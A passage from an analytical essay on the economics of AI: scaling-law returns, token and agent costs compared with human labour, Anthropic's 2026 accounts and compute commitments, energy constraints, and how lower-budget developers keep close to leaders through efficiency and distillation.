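where L is the loss, C is the compute and κ is a small number that researchers estimate from experiments. In OpenAI's 2020 measurements, κ was about 0.05. At that value, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute, and OpenAI's data covered roughly that range, with the loss falling from 6 to 3.

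These returns diminish steeply, since each 3% reduction in loss takes twice as much compute as the one before. But the loss is a logarithm, like a chess rating, so a modest change in it can reflect a large change in probability. At a loss of 6, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.25%, and at a loss of 3, about 5%. The same million-fold increase in compute therefore halved the loss and made the correct token 20 times as likely, but neither figure measures what the improvement is worth in money.

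A small fall in loss can be worth much more than it costs, partly because a developer trains a model once and can then sell many answers from it. An extra $1 billion of training pays for itself if it makes each of 10 billion answers worth 10 cents more. Small gains in reliability also matter more in long jobs. A model that makes a mistake on 2% of steps has a 36% chance of completing a 50-step job without a mistake. If better training halves its error rate, that chance rises to 61%. If a job completed without mistakes is worth $100, each attempt is then worth $24 more on average.

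Such examples show that the returns can be positive, but someone still has to fund the next doubling. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that scaling can continue only if hardware and software keep getting more efficient. In Lu's model, a developer uses the same physical resources each year, and the scaling exponent κ is 0.063. Ten years of work reduce the part of the loss that training can remove by 14% if efficiency never improves, and by 25% if it doubles every two years. "Requires" is too strong while developers can increase their budgets instead, as they have been doing, but Lu's argument applies fully once they can't.

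### Cheaper answers and larger bills

Any given level of AI performance has become much cheaper, although the best models have become more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compared the prices of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The paper attributes about a 3-fold improvement a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

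So last year's performance now sells for a fraction of last year's price, but customers who always want the best pay more every year. This higher spending also explains some of the apparent progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test fixed, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and programming, although the programming data covered only 19 models.

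Customers don't necessarily spend less when the price falls, because they may use more. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* announces an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens. OpenAI's revenue will stay the same if customers use five times as many tokens, but keeping its profit the same may require even more usage. If processing a million tokens costs OpenAI 10 cents, the cut reduces its margin from 90 cents to 10 cents, and it needs nine times the volume to make the same profit.

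Customers have been using more AI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, an index of token prices fell from over $2 per million in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September, yet companies were still struggling with rising AI costs. If a company paid half as much per token and its bill still rose, it must have more than doubled its use. Use would grow this way if AI had become worth using for more jobs, but some of the extra use was probably waste. R&D World describes companies encouraging heavy use of AI with few cost controls, a practice called "tokenmaxxing" that quickly became unpopular.

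### An agent's hour and an engineer's hour

Whether AI pays for itself on a task depends partly on what a person would charge to do it. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a chart from METR to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work. He took the longest tasks an agent could complete half of the time and divided the agent's cost by the time a person would need. For comparison, a human software engineer cost $120 an hour.

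| Agent | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

On these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. At two hours, its average cost is $120 an hour, the same as the engineer's. But the extra hour and a quarter costs $230, or $184 an hour, so the marginal cost exceeds the engineer's. The agent also fails half of these tasks. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as agents took on longer tasks, and concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind what was technically possible. He warned that the chart covered few models and that some of the OpenAI prices were METR's estimates.

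A more serious problem is that the method divides the spending limit per task by the time horizon, but an agent needn't spend up to its limit. METR's chart shows how each agent performs under a given limit. A high limit mostly helps an agent finish a few very long tasks, which raise its measured time horizon. The method therefore assigns an ordinary two-hour task roughly the cost of the longest ones.

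Agents actually spent far less in METR's tests. When GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours, its tokens cost a median of $1.29. Across recent models, successful attempts near the time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen as the models have improved. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months. These figures probably make agents look somewhat too cheap, because an agent is more likely to succeed on tasks that are easy for their length. But at about 3% of the human cost, agents could fail many times and still cost less than a person.

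Failures matter much more on longer jobs. *Agent economics* starts from the idea that an agent has a half-life, the length of job on which it succeeds half of the time, and that its chance of success halves again with each further half-life. If h is the half-life, it succeeds on a job of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). If each hour of work costs c, the average cost per success is

c × t × 2^(t/h)

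A person paid w an hour costs w × t. The agent is cheaper only when t is below h × log₂(w/c). The table starts from a half-life of two hours and the 3% figure.

| | Longest job on which the agent is cheaper |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10 hours |
| Price falls tenfold | 17 hours |
| Half-life rises tenfold | 101 hours |

Making an AI agent ten times more reliable helps ten times as much as cutting its price tenfold, which helps only a little. This is one of the better arguments for capability over efficiency, because no realistic price cut makes up for an agent that goes off task after two hours.

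The formula assumes that a failed job must restart from the beginning, which is often unnecessary. An agent with a two-hour half-life that attempts a ten-hour job without dividing it needs 32 attempts on average, or 320 hours of work per success. If the job can be split into five two-hour parts and a program can check each one, the agent needs an average of two attempts per part, or 20 hours in total. So when work is easy to divide and check, a cheap, unreliable agent can handle jobs well beyond the limit in the table.

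### What a researcher's AI bill buys

AI companies use their own models heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. It also estimates that agents given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours completed 23% of them without help in March and 46% in October.

If an engineer's time costs $120 an hour, a three-hour task is worth $360. The agents would need to complete about seven useful tasks of that length a day for each researcher to be worth $2,400, which would take about 15 attempts. This seems possible when many agents run at once, and OpenAI's researchers presumably cost more than $120 an hour, which would lower the number of tasks needed. But a success rate can't show whether the agents complete that many tasks, or whether anyone would have paid a person to do them.

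The average also combines kinds of work with very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models. If someone notices each failure and tries again, a check takes 1.3 attempts on average and a coding task takes four. The heaviest users' costs reached $23,000 a day, enough to pay for nearly five 40-hour weeks of an engineer's time.

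The $2,400 figure uses list prices, which are higher than what the computing costs OpenAI. List prices are the right measure if OpenAI could have sold the same computing power to customers, because its opportunity cost is what those customers would have paid. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle at night, $2,400 is much too high.

In studies of programmers, the measured gain from AI depends heavily on what counts as output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise proportionately. For a company that pays $1,000 a day for a developer and adds $200 of AI, these gains would cut the cost per unit of activity by 57% but the cost per release by only 8%. If the AI cost $300 a day, a release would cost the same as it did without AI.

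The second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It followed 802 developers whose company had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they submitted did double, and the company didn't later undo a larger share of them, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall. However, the developers could also have doubled the number by splitting their work into smaller changes.

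### Anthropic's accounts

A company's accounts measure output in money, which avoids some of these problems. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and had to publish its finances. The table combines the original filing, as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI* and Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, with the November amendment, as described by 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic更新招股书*. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the totals minus the later quarters.

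| Quarter | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 | −$1.67 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.57 billion |

At the beginning of 2025, Anthropic earned only 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. The accounts show that its average efficiency has since improved greatly, even as its models became more capable and its spending grew.

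The marginal figures are less smooth. Between the first and second quarters, each extra dollar of compute came with about $3 of extra revenue. Between the second and third, it came with about $1.25. The gross return was still positive, but an extra dollar that brings in $1.25 leaves only 25 cents for salaries, sales and everything else. (Revenue and compute also rise for separate reasons, so this isn't a clean measurement of what the extra computers earned.)

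Anthropic's return to a loss is weak evidence that its AI does not pay for the resources it uses. According to 吕, the third quarter's costs included about $2 billion for a programme that matches charitable donations, which involved no cash. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is even weaker evidence. Nolan attributes $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes, a kind of debt that holders can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

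Critics of AI companies sometimes accept that selling a finished model's answers is profitable, but say that research uses up the profit. Anthropic's accounts don't fully separate the two. The compute figure includes spending beyond serving customers, as Sacra points out, so revenue minus compute is a rough lower limit on the profit from running models. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left after paying for all of its computing, so it must have had at least that much left after paying for the computing that served customers. In the second quarter, it made an operating profit even after subtracting that quarter's research spending.

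### Earning back the cost before the next model

Those research costs mostly pay for future models, while the revenue comes from models that Anthropic trained earlier. A quarter's profit or loss therefore doesn't show whether each model earns back its own cost.

Suppose each model earns m times its training cost in the year after training, once the company has paid to run it, and nothing after that. Suppose also that each year's model costs g times as much to train as the last. If the last model cost T, this year's profit is

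(m − g) × T

Suppose each of a company's AI models earns twice what it cost, and each costs three times as much as the last. If the company spent $1 billion on its last model, it earns $2 billion from it while spending $3 billion on the next, so it loses $1 billion that year and $3 billion the year after. Now suppose each model earns only 80% of what it cost, and each costs half as much as the last. Every model loses money, but the company reports a profit because it is cutting its research spending. To find out whether the models earn back what they cost, one has to track each model's cost and revenue separately.

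A model has only a short time to earn back its cost. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If that share held through the second and third quarters, new models together would have earned about $23 billion in those six months. Anthropic spent about $15.5 billion on all its computing in that period, including for older models and research on future ones, so the new models would have more than covered it.

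Anthropic also had about $12.7 billion of other operating costs in those six months, including pay and donations, and it needed revenue from older models as well to come out slightly ahead. The calculation leaves out what Anthropic spent on the new models before April, but its total computing costs were much lower then, so including this spending would probably not change the result for compute. The calculation also groups models together, so a few very successful ones could be paying for others that never earned back their costs.

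The short life of a model also makes delays expensive. If a model takes three months longer than planned to win customers, it may lose half the time available to earn back its cost.

### Earnings and investors' money

A company whose returns turn negative can keep growing on investors' money, whereas a worm in the same position has to live off its own reserves. System B's second 100 units lost 10, which would normally be a reason not to buy them, but an investor willing to lose 1,000 could fund a hundred such expansions. The investor might hope that later expansions will earn more, or that another investor will pay more for the shares. Until that money runs out, growth shows only that investors expect positive returns.

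Anthropic has built its reserves far more from investors' money than from its own earnings. Parekh reports that financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, about 28 times the $3.9 billion in cash that the business generated. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion more when its shares began trading in November.

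The new money alone could cover operating losses at the third quarter's rate for 36 years. But Anthropic has promised to buy or lease $895.4 billion of computing power and infrastructure, according to 吕, with about $69.8 billion due in the year from October 2026. About $214 billion of the total depends on conditions, such as partners securing funding. If computing again takes 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue that year to cover the $69.8 billion. It would reach that if its revenue grew by about 24% every quarter. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

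That is a plausible target, although *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that later commitments will require annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, and that demand for some of Anthropic's products may be close to saturation. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's contracts require it to keep paying for its computers, while its customers can leave at any time. Of the $630 billion in agreements examined in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), 70% is non-cancellable.

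Such contracts weaken the point that a system can avoid negative returns by leaving resources unused. Anthropic can switch off computers it doesn't need but still has to pay for them. Once it has signed, it gains from running almost any paid job, even at a price too low to cover the contract. Using the computers then has a positive marginal net return, even though the net return on having rented them is negative.

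Close to half of the $34 billion in OpenAI costs discussed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* went to Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power. Money that Microsoft invests in OpenAI can therefore return to it as sales. The computers do useful work, but those sales are poor evidence that the final customers value AI enough to pay for it.

OpenAI describes its growth as a cycle in which better AI attracts more users, whose payments help to fund better AI. Crawlviati says something very similar about transworms and food. When the payments fall short, OpenAI needs money from investors, who can become less willing to provide it. 吕 cites market reports that OpenAI has lowered the target for its next round of funding from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation would still show considerable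 confidence in the company, but even a small change in investors' confidence can affect how many computers it can buy.

### When money can't buy more

A company with plenty of money may still have to pay more than the usual price for computing power it needs quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the third-quarter loss to the $5 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute. Sacra reports that Anthropic mainly blames the higher price of this compute for its lower margin. If each dollar of compute had supported as much revenue as in the second quarter, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less on compute in the third quarter and made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion, even with the donations.

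Some shortages are harder to fix with money. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* identifies delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support. Electricity would be a small part of the cost of running a brain-like AI, but a company that can't get a grid connection can't benefit from that.

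A delay can turn a profitable investment into a loss. Suppose a data centre earns 30% of its cost each year, after running costs, until its chips become obsolete five years after purchase. It earns back 150% of its cost if it opens immediately, but only 90% if the chips wait two years for power. The owner could order the chips later, but other buyers might have taken the whole supply by then.

The agency expects the world's data centres to roughly double their electricity use, from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030, which is growth of about 16% a year. AI accounts for around three quarters of the increase, so its own use should grow faster than this. But Anthropic's spending on compute more than quadrupled in a year, and AI companies as a group can't keep up anything like that pace on 16% more electricity a year. They would have to get much more computing out of each kilowatt-hour,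 through the efficiency doublings Lu describes, or outbid other users for the power.

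## Whether AI developers with more compute outrun more efficient ones

A developer that can't outbid its rivals for chips and power has to get more out of the ones it has. Many Chinese developers are in this position, partly because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two leading Chinese developers, combined. So far, developers like these have neither overtaken the Americans nor fallen further and further behind, which suggests that neither efficiency nor compute alone decides the contest.

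### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Training a program to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of such savings. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that every developer can reach a higher level for the same money. The biggest spender therefore gets each new capability before the others do.

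Suppose training a model to a given capability costs $100 million and the cost halves every year. A developer with $10 million can afford it after about three years, and one with $1 million after nearly seven. By then, a developer with $100 million can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

How much this lead is worth depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one adds almost nothing, and developers who are behind can catch up. When a model crosses a threshold and can do something new, its developer may have no competitors for a while. In high-speed trading or a lawsuit, a slight advantage over the opponent can be enough to win everything.

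The model assumes that budgets stay constant and everyone has the same methods. In practice, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, both of which widen the gap between them and other developers.

### Twice the compute, four times the output

A large developer may also be more efficient because of its size. Developers can often save on running a model by training it more, or save on training by letting a weaker model make more attempts. Epoch AI represents this trade with a formula:

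output ∝ I × T^c

T is training compute, I is the compute for running the model, and c measures how much running compute a developer saves by training more. Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, though it could be quite different. If c is 1, using ten times as much training compute cuts the running compute needed for the same output to a tenth. The table gives Epoch AI's example, with compute in units of 10²⁶ operations.

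| Model | Training compute | Running compute | Total | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B (more copies) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C (more training) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D (both) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model D uses twice as much compute as model A and produces four times the output, so its average efficiency is twice as high. With the worms, the bigger animal got less out of each bacterium. The difference is that a developer trains a model only once, however many copies it runs. Ten times the compute produces 100 times the output if c is 1, and about 32 times if c is 0.5.

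The trade usually works over only a few orders of magnitude, and on any particular task a model stops improving after some amount of training. The formula also leaves out prices. If selling four times as much output halves the price, revenue only doubles, growing no faster than compute. The advantage goes to whoever has the trained model, even if someone else paid for it. A company that downloads an open model, one whose developer has published its weights, gets the benefit of T for free.

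### Methods that favour large developers

New methods can also help large developers more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with the Transformer design, which most current models use, and others with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that the saving was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models and 352-fold at the scale of 2023's.

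Suppose a new method doubles a small developer's effective compute but quadruples that of a rival with ten times as many chips. The gap in effective compute then grows from tenfold to twentyfold. The small developer may not realise the method is worth using, because it looks unremarkable in small tests.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while the largest models now have trillions. The figures for 2017 and 2023 are therefore long extrapolations. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped at every scale by about the same factor. (The 6,930-fold efficiency gain in Tadepalli's analysis came from an earlier version of this research. The newer version puts the gain at 3,360-fold.)

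### Why the lead may shrink

Hans Gundlach, who led that research, also led a paper that points the other way. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models with small budgets, which they call "meek", will come close to the best ones. They start from a scaling law with a floor:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss and C is the number of training operations. No amount of training can bring the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute per dollar therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for every developer.

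Suppose one developer always spends $1,000 on training a model and another spends $10,000, and that a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations at the start.

| | Loss with $1,000 | Loss with $10,000 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2.55 | 2.29 | 0.26 |
| Ten years later | 1.80 | 1.77 | 0.03 |

The richer developer still has ten times as much compute, but its advantage in loss has shrunk by 88%. Methods that favour large developers change this only slightly. If they turned the tenfold gap into a twentyfold one, the final difference in loss would be 0.038 instead of 0.031.

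The paper's main case is less favorable to the meek developer, whose budget stays at $1,000 while the leader's grows 3.6-fold a year. By the paper's formula, the difference in loss between the two developers peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is then spending about 340,000 times as much.

The same formula gives a very different result if we measure the lead in time. In the table, the poorer developer is always about 20 months behind, because that is how long effective compute takes to grow tenfold. In the paper's main case, the delay grows by about 11 months every year, so the meek developer takes nearly ten years to reach the loss that the leader reaches in five.

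The conclusion that size matters less and less assumes that loss on a fixed kind of text measures useful advantage. Gundlach and colleagues support this assumption by showing that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, would also converge. But an exam has a maximum score, so scores can converge simply because models approach that maximum. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

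They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. With a 5% chance of error, the observer needs 2.65 tokens divided by the difference in loss. In the table, this rises from about 10 tokens at the start to 86 after ten years, which is still less than a typical paragraph. The two models are far from identical, although a customer can't see the exact probabilities the observer would use.

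A small difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in an important ability. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum. Two models predict everything else equally well, but one gives the right answer a probability of 99% and the other gives it 1%. Their losses differ by less than 0.005, although only one can do arithmetic. The paper acknowledges this problem, and also leaves open whether its result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from text written by AI, which are now important parts of training.

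### How developers with less compute keep up

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute needs something that helps it more than it helps them to close the gap. If a new method makes everyone twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold. Epoch AI uses this test to judge whether developers with less compute can keep up by inventing new methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models.

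A developer with less compute seems unlikely to make up the difference by inventing better methods. A shortage of chips gives a developer such as DeepSeek a strong reason to find ways to use less compute. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and the leaders can run more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and the first models that reason at length.

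Copying takes fewer resources than inventing. Within seven months and with little public information, a small academic team built a program to rival AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The team's program scored about 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the copier still has to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can copy too, especially from developers who publish their models.

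*Distillation* is more promising. The developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Strictly, the term means training on the stronger model's full output probabilities, which outsiders usually can't see. Epoch AI finds the evidence patchy, but thinks distillation might cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and for narrow skills by much more.

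Distillation also takes little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill its R1 model into smaller ones. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens. Even at $25 per million, those tokens would cost only $2.5 million.

But a much smaller model can't learn everything its teacher has learned. The table shows how R1 and some of the models distilled from it scored on three tests.

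| Model | Active parameters | School competition maths (MATH) | Harder competition maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps 86% of R1's score on the easiest test but only 36% on the harder maths, so looking only at the easiest test would make it seem that distillation had closed most of the gap.

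Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it. It concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up for the shortage, though a breakthrough could change that.

### How far behind the followers are

In the most recent measurement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how well the two models break into simulated computer networks. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. In July, AISI had estimated that the best open models were 4–7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. It thinks the July estimate still broadly holds.

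Epoch AI's figures are similar. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6–7 months for hacking. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between open and closed models from January to May 2026. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American.

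These gaps are shorter than you would expect from the difference in compute. At the rates in *Meek Models*, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be 20 months behind if budgets stayed constant, or about 10 months behind if everyone's budget grew 3.6-fold a year. The followers must be getting more out of each unit of compute.

Individual models show this too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, GPT-5 scores 150 and Kimi scores 148, which is within the margin of error. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, general progress over those months would explain a saving of about 1.6-fold. That leaves a factor of about seven to explain. xAI's Grok 4 scores 147, although xAI may have used 86 times as much compute as Moonshot. (The compute figures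 for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.)

The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI depends heavily on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated it at 6% for June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-run newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% in October. But in July, British and American government testers gave China's Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for hacking, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

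The same model did very well at office work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rates it 1543 for producing spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574. By the chess formula, a 31-point gap means Kimi would do better about 46% of the time.

Followers have occasionally passed one of the leaders. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index combining several tests. This is the best evidence against the view that followers can't pass the leaders, but one index doesn't show that Kimi is better overall. All of these comparisons also leave out models that the leaders haven't released.

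The models that are catching up aren't always small or cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes nearly an hour per task on the office-work test and costs more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which it beats. Moonshot therefore seems to be catching up partly by building larger models, not only by making them more efficient. However, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that found Chinese open models drastically cheaper to use than leading American ones.

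### Borrowed efficiency

People disagree about how much of the followers' success comes from distillation, which is training on another model's outputs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

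Epoch AI's rough estimate is consistent with both views. If distillation cut Moonshot's compute threefold, it would explain a good part of the sevenfold difference in compute between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. Better methods, copying and errors in the estimates would have to explain the remaining factor of 2.3. If distillation cut compute only 1.5-fold, those other causes would have to explain a factor of about 4.7. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because the amount of compute Moonshot used doesn't show what it learned from other companies' models.

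Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because many companies could buy the same outputs but few are only four months behind. Epoch AI also points out that a model usually needs large-scale practice by trial and error to reason well in many settings, and a follower has to pay for that practice itself.

Still, some of the followers' efficiency probably depends on the leaders' spending. Leaders pay for the experiments that show which methods don't work and for training the models that followers learn from. Counting only a follower's own compute therefore understates the resources behind its model. The bacteria that live off food broken down by other cells look efficient for the same reason. If leaders kept their best models to themselves, followers would lose some of this help, though they could still invent methods and buy more chips.

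A follower can also harm a leader without overtaking it. Suppose a leader's model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month after running costs, until a rival offers something as good for much less and the leader's earnings stop. If the rival takes seven months, the leader earns $1.4 billion and makes a profit, but if it takes four, the leader earns $800 million and its net return on the model is negative. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so a few months can matter a great deal. But if losses like these made the leader spend less on its next model, the follower would have less to copy.
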